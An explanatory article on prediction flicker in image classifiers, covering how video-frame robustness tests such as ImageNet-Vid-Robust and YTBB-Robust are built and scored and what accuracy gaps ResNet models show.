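# Prediction flicker: whether image classifiers that are right on one video frame stay right on the next

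## What flicker is and why nearby frames test a classifier

Prediction flicker occurs when image-recognition software labels an object correctly in one video frame and wrongly in another a fraction of a second away, although a person sees the same object in the same scene in both. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives an example from a BBC film. A polar bear moves almost imperceptibly between frames, and the score that the neural network InceptionResNet-V2 assigns to the correct class falls abruptly. The network was good by the standards of its day, and its top answer was right about 80% of the time on a standard test of still photographs.

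Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues write in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* that engineers have mostly accepted flicker as normal for image-based models. They also link it to the death of a pedestrian in a 2018 collision with a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. Newer models are still sensitive to small changes in an image. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash change some of their answers about an image when it is shifted by a few pixels.

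### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes this grid and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which apply many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants. By the last layers, the network has reduced the grid to a single vector of numbers, the embedding, from which it computes a raw score for every class on the list. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The share of class c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all classes, where s is the raw score. People usually read a class's share as the network's confidence in that class, and the class with the largest share becomes the top label.

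The top label depends only on which class has the highest score. The correct class can drop from 0.95 to 0.55 and still rank first, but a drop from 0.41 to 0.39 puts it behind a class at 0.40.

Engineers set the constants by training the network. They run it on images whose labels they know (the training set) and adjust the constants step by step to reduce the errors. Then they measure accuracy on a test set, a separate collection of labelled images kept out of training. Most of the work on flicker used networks trained on images from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a survey of automated content analysis, gives as a popular example ResNet-50, a network with fifty layers trained on a million ImageNet images in 1,000 object categories.

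Engineers usually run an image classifier on video one frame at a time. Each output is independent of the one before, so a correct label on one frame does not help the classifier label the next. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons for this approach in *Instant Video Models*. Image datasets are more varied and easier to get than video datasets, training on them takes far less computing power and memory, and a model that improves on single frames often improves on video too.

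*Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) gives an early example of flicker on fixed street cameras. It tested YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. In images of a New York alley taken one second apart, two cars stayed in view for about twenty seconds, but YOLO occasionally detected only one. At a café, one person was present for about twelve seconds while YOLO's count varied between zero, one and two.

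Classifiers trained on photographs can also make errors on video that have little to do with flicker. People tend to centre the subject of a photograph and wait for a clear view, whereas objects in video are often small, off-centre or moving. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran ImageNet networks of twelve designs on frames from YouTube videos without any adaptation, and accuracy fell by 27% on average. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new data. Gu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all their models on video frames before comparing neighbouring frames, to reduce the errors unrelated to flicker.

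### Why ordinary accuracy misses flicker

An ordinary test set consists of unrelated photographs. The network labels each one once, and accuracy is the fraction it labels correctly. This figure doesn't show whether the network fails on entire scenes or makes occasional errors within scenes it mostly gets right.

Suppose two classifiers label ten video clips of ten frames each. Classifier A labels every frame correctly in eight clips and gives the same wrong label to every frame of the other two. Classifier B gets eight frames right in each clip, with its two errors at irregular points. Both are right on 80 of the 100 frames. Testing them on one random frame from each clip would not separate them either, since both would score 80% on average. But someone watching the output would see B's label change during every clip, while A's stayed the same throughout each one. If a clip counts as correct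 only when every frame is right, A scores 80% and B scores zero.

*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) shows a real pair of this kind. Two detectors follow the same pedestrian and get the same mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors. One draws a box that leaves out the feet but stays steady from frame to frame, while the other's box jumps around.

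Gu and colleagues point out that comparing average accuracy on two sets of neighbouring frames does not reveal flicker, because the frames come from the same source and are equally hard. Suppose a classifier has accuracy *a* on both frames of a pair, and when it is right on the first, it is right on the second with probability *r* (its conditional accuracy). Then a share *a*(1 − *r*) of all pairs goes from right to wrong. Accuracy on the second frame is still *a*, so an equal share must go from wrong to right, and the average does not change. For a classifier with 80% accuracy on both frames, *r* can lie anywhere from 0.75, where 40% of pairs change between right and wrong, to 1, where none do.

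So a test for flicker has to compare frames in pairs or groups. Researchers choose a reference frame, called the anchor frame, and check the model on the frames just before and after it. The change in the image between the anchor and a neighbour is called a temporal perturbation. This design is useful even to people with no interest in video. A classifier might fail on a single photograph of a bear because of an odd angle, poor light, or a kind of bear that was missing from the training set. Most such reasons can be ruled out if the same classifier was right a thirtieth of a second earlier, on the same bear from the same angle. The remaining explanation is that the correct answer depended on some detail of the image that a person would not use.

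### Steady errors and real changes

A label can stay the same from frame to frame and still be wrong, as Classifier A's is in its two bad clips, and a measure of flicker alone will not detect the error. Zhang and Wang's measure of interrupted detection counts how often an object goes from detected to missed or back, and divides by the number of frames minus one. An object that the detector never finds therefore gets a perfect score of zero, the same as one it always finds.

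A steadier classifier can be less accurate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested ways of smoothing the labels that a traffic-sign system produces over time. One variant locked onto a label as soon as the classifier was confident, so it preserved early mistakes as well as correct labels. It kept the same label across 98.76% of consecutive observations and was right on 62.64% of signs. Another variant took a vote over the last few labels and never locked. It kept the same label across 97.77% of consecutive observations and was right on 65.17% of signs.

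Smoothing works only if some of the frames are correct. Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, examined 95 hoverflies, which their detector often confused with bees. The detector failed on 16 of them in the frame being scored. The five preceding frames contained correct detections good enough to repair the error in only one of those 16 cases. The other 15 errors are a separate problem from flicker, because the preceding frames lacked the correct detections needed to repair them. The detector had trained on these images, so the proportions could well differ on new footage.

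Sometimes the label should change, as when the bear walks out of shot or a dog turns its head until only a patch of fur is visible. Dutson and colleagues warn against smoothing away these real changes. A model that always repeated its first output would be perfectly stable, but it would miss them. For single-label classifiers, Shankar and colleagues had human reviewers remove any pair of frames that did not look alike.

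Camera movement can look like flicker when software labels every pixel rather than the whole image, because a pixel that covers road in one frame might cover a roof in the next. Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, examined such labels in footage from a moving drone. Between consecutive sampled frames, 30.25% of pixels changed label. When Jamwal used depth and camera position to compare each point in the scene with itself, the figure fell to 26.24%, so the camera's motion accounted for about an eighth of the apparent flicker.

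The remaining cases are flicker proper, in which the label changes but a human viewer sees no change in the content of the scene. Some of these label changes are unavoidable. If a bear walks off into fog, and the classifier is right at the start and wrong at the end, there must be a first wrong frame, and it will look almost exactly like the frame before it. A single change of this kind is not a serious fault. Frequent changes in clear views, or a label that switches back and forth, are much harder to excuse.

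### What differs between two frames

At thirty frames a second, neighbouring frames are about 33 milliseconds apart. In that time the object or the camera moves a little, so edges land on slightly different pixels, and an animal shifts its pose. Blur varies with the speed of movement. Many cameras read their sensor row by row, which distorts fast-moving objects (the rolling-shutter effect). Light varies, especially under electric lamps that pulse with the mains. The sensor adds random noise to every pixel, and video compression leaves small artefacts that differ from frame to frame. Outdoors, there may also be rain or snow, or a passing car may cover part of the object. These changes may cause a detector to find an object confidently in one frame and miss it in the next, though it is still visible. *Albireo* (2026), which concerns object detection on small devices, calls this "detector flicker".

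Any of these can be enough, and removing the obvious ones does not eliminate flicker. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes experiments in which a camera filmed motionless 3D models under a lamp that does not pulse, with frames taken straight from the camera to avoid compression. Detection improved, but the number of objects detected still varied noticeably. The most likely remaining source of variation is the camera itself. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung et al., 2022) also lists sensor noise, along with changes in lighting, as a reason why one detector gives different results on two images that look the same to people.

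### Adversarial examples and flickering pictures

Flicker resembles a better-known weakness of neural networks, the adversarial example. This is an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker searches a huge number of possible alterations for one that works, whereas flicker occurs on whatever frames the camera happens to record. An adversarial example therefore proves that a small harmful change exists, but it doesn't show whether that change would ever occur in practice. Flicker is evidence of how often ordinary changes cause errors. Some video tests borrow from adversarial testing by scoring a model on the worst frame near the anchor, but that frame comes from a set of at most a couple of dozen real ones.

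The changes between video frames are also much larger than adversarial ones. Researchers often measure an adversarial change by the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and typically allow no more than 16. Gu and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 pairs of video frames 66 milliseconds apart and found an average of 213. Two frames that look alike can differ this much because a dark edge moving across a bright background is enough to change one pixel from nearly black to nearly white. Among the pairs where a model was right on the anchor and wrong on the neighbour, fewer than one in 10,000 fell within the adversarial limit. For nearly all of these failures, a defence that works perfectly within that limit therefore offers no guarantee.

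In work on AI-generated video, "flicker" refers to instability in the picture itself, whereas prediction flicker can occur in flawless footage. *World Consistency Score* (2025), a proposed quality measure for AI-generated video, uses the word for pixels that change back and forth, lighting that does not match between frames, and surface texture that appears and disappears, all without any real motion in the scene. The two kinds of flicker share a measurement problem. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) notes that, for reconstructed video, quality scores computed on each frame and then averaged cannot detect errors that come from fluctuation.

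## How the video tests are built and scored

In 2019, two groups working at the same time built large tests from neighbouring video frames. Both picked random anchor frames from YouTube footage and compared each anchor with frames up to about a third of a second away. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) reported their results in *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos*, an early version of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They put their own median accuracy loss at 16% and the loss that Gu and colleagues had measured at around 3%. They attribute most of the difference to how each group scored its models. The groups also chose their frames differently, and only one had people check them.

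### Anchors from YouTube-BoundingBoxes

Gu and colleagues took their frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of about 380,000 video clips in which people have marked 23 kinds of common object and animal. Real, Shlens and colleagues (2017), who assembled it, wanted footage like what people record on a hand-held phone, so they kept only videos with fewer than 100 views, which removed many professionally edited clips. They also filtered out slide shows and videos with unusually short scenes, and cut the rest into clips of about 19 seconds.

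People then labelled the clips in four stages. One person looked at five frames from a clip and discarded it if the target object was absent. Three people went through each remaining clip at one frame per second and voted on whether the object was in each frame. Another person drew a box around the object, and one or three more checked the box. Real and colleagues put the accuracy of the labels above 95% for every class. The labels are far from complete, though, because annotators followed only one object through each clip. Footage of someone walking a dog may be labelled "dog" but not "person".

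For classes that are rare on YouTube, Real and colleagues first ran image classifiers over their sample and dropped the videos least likely to contain any of the 23 classes. Shankar and colleagues objected to this step in their early paper. If neural networks helped choose the videos, the collection may lean towards videos that are easy for networks to classify, and a test built on it would make flicker look rarer than it is. Real and colleagues had foreseen the problem and set the classifiers' thresholds low, so that plenty of clips without the object still reached the human annotators. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a video in which the classifiers missed the object completely would probably never have reached the annotators.

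Gu and colleagues split about 210,000 of the videos into training, validation and test groups. They cut the videos into shots that each follow a single object, and drew one random frame from each of 56,209 shots. These frames are the anchors for all three groups, so the models trained on some of them and the test used others. They also extracted the five frames before and the five after each anchor, and no model trained on these neighbours. At 15 frames a second, the neighbours are 67, 133, 200, 267 and 333 milliseconds from the anchor.

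Each neighbouring frame took the label of its anchor frame. Gu and colleagues describe no human check that the object was still visible or that the two frames looked alike. A third of a second usually makes little difference to the picture. But if the camera turns quickly, the object may be blurred and at the edge of the frame, so an error on that frame is not flicker.

### ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust

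Shankar and colleagues added the missing check. They built two test sets, and four expert reviewers looked at every frame that went into them.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from ImageNet-Vid, a video collection in which every frame has labels for 30 classes of object. Across the whole collection, the median video length is 12 seconds and the median frame rate is 29 frames a second. The validation set has 1,314 videos. YTBB-Robust comes from YouTube-BoundingBoxes and reuses 2,467 of the anchors that Gu and colleagues had selected. For both datasets, Shankar and colleagues took one anchor per video and the ten frames on each side of it, or fewer if the anchor was near the start or end of the video, at the video's own frame rate.

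Reviewers first inspected each YouTube anchor and added the objects that the original annotators had left out. They changed the labels of 834 anchors, 41% of those that ended up in the test set, and added an average of half a label per anchor. This is compatible with the accuracy that Real and colleagues report, since most of the existing labels were correct, even where others were missing. Missing labels can distort a measurement of flicker, however. If "dog" is the only label on record, a classifier that answers "dog" on one frame and "person" on the next is marked wrong on the second, although both answers describe the picture. Shankar and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any of the labels. Under this rule, a classifier that alternates between "dog" and "person" gets a perfect score when both are labeled, even though someone watching the output would see it change.

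For each pair of anchor and neighbour frames, a reviewer then decided whether the label was right for both and whether the frames looked alike. Reviewers were told to reject a pair if there was significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, and to record the reason as one of these or "other". They also rejected a pair if a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the frames. They could mark a pair "unsure".

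Reviewers saw one pair of frames at a time and never a whole clip. People often fail to notice large changes in a scene, an effect psychologists call change blindness. Shankar and colleagues feared that reviewers who watched a sequence would miss changes that are obvious when the first and last frames are side by side.

In a second round, all the reviewers together went over every pair that anyone had marked as dissimilar, mislabelled or unsure. A pair counted as similar only if a strict majority said so, which with four reviewers means at least three.

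| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

The two sets together have 3,139 anchors, with a median of 20 accepted neighbours per anchor. In the early version, which covers only ImageNet-Vid, the four reviewers each checked about 6,500 pairs in the first round. That adds up to roughly the total number of pairs, so it seems that a single person looked at each one. Only rejected pairs were reviewed again, so any remaining mistakes are more likely to be dissimilar pairs that were wrongly accepted.

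Review takes time, so the test is smaller. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchors, so the 95% confidence interval around a model's accuracy extends about three percentage points on either side. A difference of a point or two between models may be noise.

### From a thousand classes to thirty

Gu and colleagues trained all their models on the 23 YouTube classes, so the models' output classes matched the labels. Shankar and colleagues also wanted to test off-the-shelf models, which predict the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet training set. These classes are much narrower than the video labels. For example, ImageNet has several kinds of bear, where the video collection has just "bear".

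WordNet, a database of English that places each noun under more general nouns, connects the two lists. For example, "brown bear" comes under "bear", and "bear" under "animal". By the count in the early version, 288 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes come under the 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid. A model's score for "bear" can then be the highest of its scores for the kinds of bear. In YouTube-BoundingBoxes, the mapping works for every class except "skateboard", which has no counterpart in ImageNet.

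For some classes the match is poor. ImageNet has no general class for people, only baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. An ImageNet model can get credit for recognising someone in a kitchen only by predicting one of these three classes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, suggest that such mismatches are why accuracy on the YouTube anchors is harder to predict from ImageNet accuracy.

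Mapping to broad classes also hides some flicker. If a prediction changes from one dog breed to another and back, it counts as "dog" throughout. Scoring the same footage with the original 1,000 classes would show more changes, although many people couldn't name the breed either.

### Conditional accuracy

Gu and colleagues scored their models by conditional accuracy. Write *f*(*x*) for the label that the model gives to image *x*, *x*₀ for the anchor, *x*ⱼ for the frame *j* steps away, and *y* for the correct label. The conditional accuracy at distance *j* is

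P( *f*(*x*ⱼ) = *y* | *f*(*x*₀) = *y* ),

where the upright bar means "given that". To estimate it, one counts the pairs on which the model is right both times and divides by the number on which it is right on the anchor. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 anchors, and on 760 of those 800 it is also right two steps later, its conditional accuracy at that distance is 760/800, or 95%. Gu and colleagues computed this for each of their five distances and used the average as a summary.

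The score excludes the 200 anchors that the model got wrong. This is sensible, because a model that never recognised the dog has no correct answer to lose. But it also means that two models get their scores on different images. The anchors that the weaker model got right are probably the easier ones, so the comparison may be biased in its favour. One way to avoid this is to compare the two models only on anchors that both got right.

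### pm-k accuracy

Shankar and colleagues used a stricter score, which they call pm-k, for "plus or minus k". An anchor counts as a success only if the model is right on every accepted frame within *k* frames of it. For *N* anchors *a*₁ to *a*_N with labels *y*₁ to *y*_N, the formula is

acc_pm-k = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ max { *L*(*f*(*b*), *y*ᵢ) : *b* in *N*ₖ(*a*ᵢ) }.

*N*ₖ(*a*ᵢ) is the set of accepted frames around anchor *a*ᵢ, and *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum is 1 if any frame in the set is wrong. The sum of these maxima is the number of anchors with at least one error. Dividing it by *N*, the number of anchors, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share with no errors. Most published results use *k* = 10. Taori and colleagues call ordinary accuracy on the anchors pm-0, counting each anchor as a member of its own set.

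The accuracy gap is anchor accuracy minus pm-k accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of anchors and has a pm-10 accuracy of 65%. The gap is 15 points, so for 15% of all anchors the model was right on the anchor and wrong on at least one neighbour. That is 15/80, or nearly 19%, of the anchors it got right. People who quote gaps seldom make this conversion, but it matters when two models differ a lot in anchor accuracy.

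The standard score for adversarial robustness uses the same formula as pm-k accuracy, but replaces *N*ₖ(*a*ᵢ) with the set of every possible image within some distance ε of the original, called a ball of radius ε. A search of this ball can miss failures, but with twenty video frames, pm-k accuracy can be computed exactly by running the model on all of them.

The worst frame is whichever one a particular model gets wrong, so two models with the same pm-10 accuracy may have failed on different frames. In an appendix, Shankar and colleagues also tested every model on the same frames, using the neighbour of each anchor that the most models had got wrong. The gaps were smaller but still substantial.

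The version of pm-k for object detectors replaces each anchor with the neighbour on which the detector's average precision is lowest, then computes the usual accuracy score over these frames. Shankar and colleagues could apply it only to ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because YouTube-BoundingBoxes has bounding boxes for just one frame per second.

### The same errors, packed or spread

The two scores can differ completely for the same number of errors. The early paper illustrates this with a drawing of two sets of videos.

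Suppose a test has ten videos, each with an anchor and five accepted neighbours on either side. A model is right on all ten anchors and wrong on ten of the hundred neighbours. The ten errors could all fall in one video, or each video could have one error, at a different position in each.

| | All errors in one video | One error per video |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours labelled correctly | 90% | 90% |
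| Conditional accuracy at every distance | 90% | 90% |
| pm-5 accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Changes between right and wrong | 2 | 18 |

Conditional accuracy is the same in both cases because it scores each pair separately, regardless of which video the pair comes from. Pm-5 accuracy depends on how the pairs are grouped into videos, as the scores of Classifiers A and B did when a clip counted only if every frame was right.

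The last row of the table shows how often the output changes between right and wrong. In the packed case this happens twice, just before and just after the anchor, and the rest of that video is wrong. In the spread case there are 18 changes, two in each video except the two where the error falls on the first or last frame, which have one each. Judged by these changes, the pm-k score is closer to what people mean by flicker. But it can't distinguish a video with one error from a video with ten, so pm-5 accuracy would still be 0% if the model had made ten errors in every video.

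### How rare errors add up

Suppose a model is right on every anchor and has a 1% chance of error on each neighbour, independently of the others. Its conditional accuracy is 99%. The chance that it gets all twenty neighbours right is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. So about 18% of anchors have at least one neighbour that the model gets wrong, and the accuracy gap is about 18 points.

Errors on real video are not independent. If a model stops recognizing a dog when the dog turns its head, it will probably still be wrong on the next frame, which looks much the same. Errors that come in runs affect fewer anchors than the same number of errors spread out. With a 1% error rate, the gap is one point if the model is either right on all of an anchor's neighbours or wrong on all of them. At the other extreme, where no anchor has more than one error, the gap is 20 points.

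| Chance of error per neighbour | Gap if errors always come together | Gap if errors are independent | Gap if no anchor has two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 18.2 points | 20 points |
| 3% | 3 points | 45.6 points | 60 points |

The bottom row bears on the dispute between the two groups. Shankar and colleagues wrote that the small drop found by Gu and colleagues might lead people to think that video frames pose little difficulty, and offered their own larger figure as a correction. But a loss of 3% per frame is compatible with any gap from 3 to 60 points over twenty frames, and a gap of 16 points is well within that range. Both results could be true of one model on one set of videos, though its errors would have to be strongly bunched.

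The 3% and 16% figures come from different videos and different models. Gu and colleagues used ten neighbours per anchor, while Shankar and colleagues used up to twenty. All of Gu and colleagues' models had trained on frames from the same collection as the test, but many of the models that Shankar and colleagues tested had trained only on photographs. The human review also differed. Arithmetic can't convert one figure into the other, and comparing them doesn't show which models flicker more. A fair comparison needs both scores for the same model on the same frames. Shankar and colleagues computed conditional accuracy for their own models in an appendix.

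Conditional accuracy suits cases where errors average out. Someone who counts animals in hours of footage, and takes the most common label for each animal, mainly needs to know how often the classifier gets a single frame wrong. Conditional accuracy also has a separate figure for each distance in time, which shows how fast a correct answer becomes unreliable. The pm-k score suits systems that act on every frame as it arrives, where one wrong answer can trigger the brakes. Many real systems are between these two cases. If the software reacts only after three wrong frames in a row, neither score measures how often such runs occur, which is the useful quantity.

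### Is "similar" too loose a word?

The review depends on the word "significant", which has no numerical definition, so other reviewers might have drawn the line elsewhere. If many of the accepted pairs differ in ways that make the object harder to recognise, pm-k partly measures difficulty rather than flicker.

Shankar and colleagues tested the effect of the review by scoring the same kind of model, a fine-tuned ResNet-152, on the frames before and after it. The gap fell from 16.2 points to 14.6 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.2 on YTBB-Robust. Reviewers had removed about a fifth of all pairs, the ones they thought most different or mislabelled, yet at least four fifths of the gap remained. Clearly dissimilar frames are therefore a minor cause. The comparison is weaker evidence about borderline pairs that reviewers kept, and even after review, errors become more frequent as the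 neighbour gets further from the anchor. A sceptic can reduce this problem by choosing a smaller *k*, since the frames in pm-1 are right next to the anchor and it is much harder to dispute that they look the same.

Another concern is that *k* counts frames, not time. The videos in ImageNet-Vid run at 9 to 59 frames a second, so ten frames may last more than a second in one video and a sixth of a second in another. Shankar and colleagues checked the three most common frame rates, 25, 29 and 30, which make up 89% of the test set, and found gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points respectively. With only about 300 to 400 videos in each group, these gaps are close enough to suggest that frame rate has not distorted the overall result. Gu and colleagues used a fixed 15 frames a second, which avoids the problem.

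### Is the worst of twenty unfair?

The table of rare errors supports this objection. A model can be right on 99 frames in 100 and still fail on almost a fifth of anchors. Someone who reads "accuracy falls by 18 points" may well imagine a much worse model, one that is wrong on 18% of nearby frames. The score also depends on how many chances a model has to fail. Doubling a camera's frame rate doubles those chances, so pm-k accuracy over the same stretch of time falls even though the model has not changed, unless the extra errors always occur next to existing ones.

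The pm-k score measures the share of short stretches of video that a model gets through without a mistake. That is a reasonable thing to want from a safety-critical system, but the score is misleading when read as an error rate. The fixed set of worst frames helps a little, because each model gets one chance to fail per anchor instead of up to twenty. The gaps remained substantial on this set, so they can't come entirely from the number of chances. Some frames are hard for many models. However, Shankar and colleagues picked each frame because models had failed on it, so the set is still selected. The simplest remedy is to publish the average accuracy over all neighbours next to the pm-k score. Together they show roughly how many errors there are and how tightly the errors cluster.

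### Have people taken the test?

Neither of the groups that built these tests measured how well people do on them, though a gap of 15 points sounds bad partly because we assume people would have no gap. Taori and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier should have no substantial gap, since people have thoroughly reviewed the test sets to make sure the labels are correct. They cite as experimental evidence a study in which people did about equally well on the original ImageNet test photographs and on ImageNetV2, a later collection gathered in the same way. Both sets contain separate photographs, so the study didn't test people on neighbouring video frames.

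The reviewers' work is indirect evidence that people would do well, since someone confirmed that the label fitted both frames of every accepted pair. But the reviewers saw the two frames together and knew the proposed label, which is far easier than naming the object in a single frame from a list of thirty. People also make careless mistakes, and pm-10 accuracy would magnify theirs as it does a model's. A person who got one frame in a thousand wrong, at random, would fail on about 2% of anchors, and a person who got one in a hundred wrong would fail on 18%, the same as the imaginary model above.

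A proper comparison would have to show each frame on its own and give the frames around an anchor to different people, because someone who had seen the dog clearly in one frame would know what the blurred shape in the next frame was. The human gap on these test sets is probably small, but its size won't be known until someone runs this experiment.

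## Results on unmodified video frames

ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet photographs, labelled 67.5% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly. Its pm-10 accuracy, which requires a right answer on every accepted frame within ten frames of the anchor, was 15.0 points lower, at 52.5%. On YTBB-Robust, the same kind of network fell 13.2 points, from 57.0% to 43.8%. Shankar and colleagues measured these and the other figures in the table on networks available between 2019 and 2021.

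| Network and training | Anchor accuracy (95% interval) | pm-10 accuracy (95% interval) | Gap in points | Gap as a share of anchor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, photographs only | 67.5% (64.7–70.3) | 52.5% (49.5–55.5) | 15.0 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8% (78.3–83.1) | 65.7% (62.9–68.5) | 15.1 | 19% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% (82.5–86.8) | 70.2% (67.4–72.8) | 14.6 | 17% |
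| **YTBB-Robust** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, photographs only | 57.0% (54.9–59.2) | 43.8% (41.7–46.0) | 13.2 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 91.4% (90.1–92.6) | 82.0% (80.3–83.7) | 9.4 | 10% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 92.9% (91.6–93.9) | 84.7% (83.0–86.2) | 8.2 | 9% |

The last column shows how often the network gets at least one nearby frame wrong when it has labelled an object correctly. For the ResNet-50 trained on photographs, this happens more than one time in five on both test sets.

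The table gives intervals for each accuracy separately, but the interval for the gap between them is narrower because both accuracies come from the same anchors. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a gap of 15.0 points means that the classifier was right on about 166 of the 1,109 anchors but wrong on at least one nearby frame. The 95% interval for the gap extends about two points either way on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about one and a half on YTBB-Robust, so both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

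These figures also leave out some of the flicker, because the gap includes only clips in which the classifier was right on the anchor. ResNet-50 was wrong on 32.5% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but it was probably right on some of the frames around them, so its label would change in those clips too.

### The spread across models

Shankar and colleagues' supplementary tables list 45 models for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with gaps from 12.6 to 20.4 points, and 60 for YTBB-Robust, with gaps from 8.2 to 19.3. Two models that are not in the tables, CLIP and a network trained directly on worst frames, have smaller gaps of six or seven points. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, while the other network lost much of its accuracy.

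The paper's abstract gives median gaps of 16 and 10 points, but the accuracies in the tables give 17.0 and 14.9. The correction matters mostly for YTBB-Robust, where 10 points is close to the gap of a network fine-tuned on YouTube frames and too small for the collection as a whole. The paper also describes 15.0 and 13.2 as median drops for ImageNet-trained models, but these are the gaps of ResNet-50 alone.

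Years of progress on ImageNet had only slightly narrowed the gap in percentage points. In the 2019 version of the results, the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, a gap of 16.8 points. NASNet-Large, from 2018, fell from 76.7% to 61.3%, a gap of 15.4 points. Relative to anchor accuracy, the loss shrank from 34% to 20%, so the newer network kept a larger share of its correct predictions.

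### Distance in time

Gu and colleagues trained each of twelve designs twice, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet training, which gave them 24 models. Accuracy on the YouTube frames ranged from 72.5% to 80.4% for the models trained from scratch and from 83.9% to 88.7% for the others. In both groups, conditional accuracy fell as the frames got further apart, so a model that was right on the anchor was more likely to be right 67 milliseconds away than 333 milliseconds away.

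Some decline is inevitable. If the second frame came from an unrelated video, being right on the first would not make a model more likely to be right on the second, so its conditional accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy. The models pretrained on ImageNet would then have an error rate of 11% to 16%. If the loss of around 3% mentioned earlier holds for these models, their error rate on a nearly identical frame is still only about a fifth to a quarter of that.

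Shankar and colleagues also plotted pm-k accuracy against *k*, and it falls as *k* grows. Accuracy can't rise with *k*, because every larger set of frames contains the smaller ones, so the fall alone is poor evidence that distance from the anchor matters. Counting the errors at each offset separately is a better test. They did this from ten frames before the anchor to ten frames after, and found more errors at the larger offsets on both test sets.

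This could happen because small visual changes cause the errors and accumulate over time. It could also happen because the more distant frames are harder to classify, or different enough that an error is understandable. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, so the controls matter a good deal.

### Unfamiliar footage

A network trained on photographs might flicker because its training data included no video. Its predictions could have low confidence on all such footage, so that small changes would flip them. If so, training on video should remove most of the gap.

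On ImageNet-Vid, fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's anchor accuracy by 13.3 points and its pm-10 accuracy by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 15 points. On the YouTube frames, anchor accuracy rose by 34.4 points and the gap fell from 13.2 to 9.4 points.

After fine-tuning, the loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell from 22% to 19% of correctly labelled anchors, a change small enough to be chance. But in the 2019 results from Shankar and colleagues, the same share fell more for two older networks, from 34% to 24% for AlexNet and from 29% to 20% for VGG16. Fine-tuning therefore probably makes correct answers somewhat more stable, even where the gap in percentage points barely changes. Unfamiliar footage explains part of the flicker, perhaps a large part on YouTube, but a substantial amount remains.

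For almost a fifth of the anchors it classified correctly in new ImageNet-Vid videos, ResNet-50 misclassified a nearby frame. This is surprising given its training data. Shankar and colleagues used the whole training set, which has nearly 1.2 million frames from 4,000 videos, or about 300 per video. The network therefore trained on long runs of neighbouring frames with the same label, which is about as direct a way to teach stability as ordinary training offers.

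For the YouTube data, they used only the training anchors from Gu and colleagues, each from a different shot and without its neighbouring frames. The gap narrowed more on this data. This may be because a network learns more from many different scenes than from many nearly identical views of a few, but that is only a guess. The two collections also differ in their classes, their labels and how hard their videos are, and the researchers didn't vary these one at a time.

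Shankar and colleagues also tested whether the flicker comes from converting 1,000 narrow ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, but removing the conversion didn't help. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs with the 30 video classes as its labels, so its output needed no conversion. Its accuracy fell from 61.0% to 44.9%, a drop of 16.1 points (the paper incorrectly gives 15.1). After fine-tuning on video, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.9%, a drop of 17.9 points. Accuracy on anchors was also lower than for the ordinary ResNet-50. They suspect that a network learns less from broad labels.

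### Frames that really do differ

The human review narrowed the gap only slightly, as reported above. Shankar and colleagues give the accuracies behind this result for the fine-tuned ResNet-152.

| | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, before review | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, after review | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| YTBB-Robust, before review | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 |
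| YTBB-Robust, after review | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

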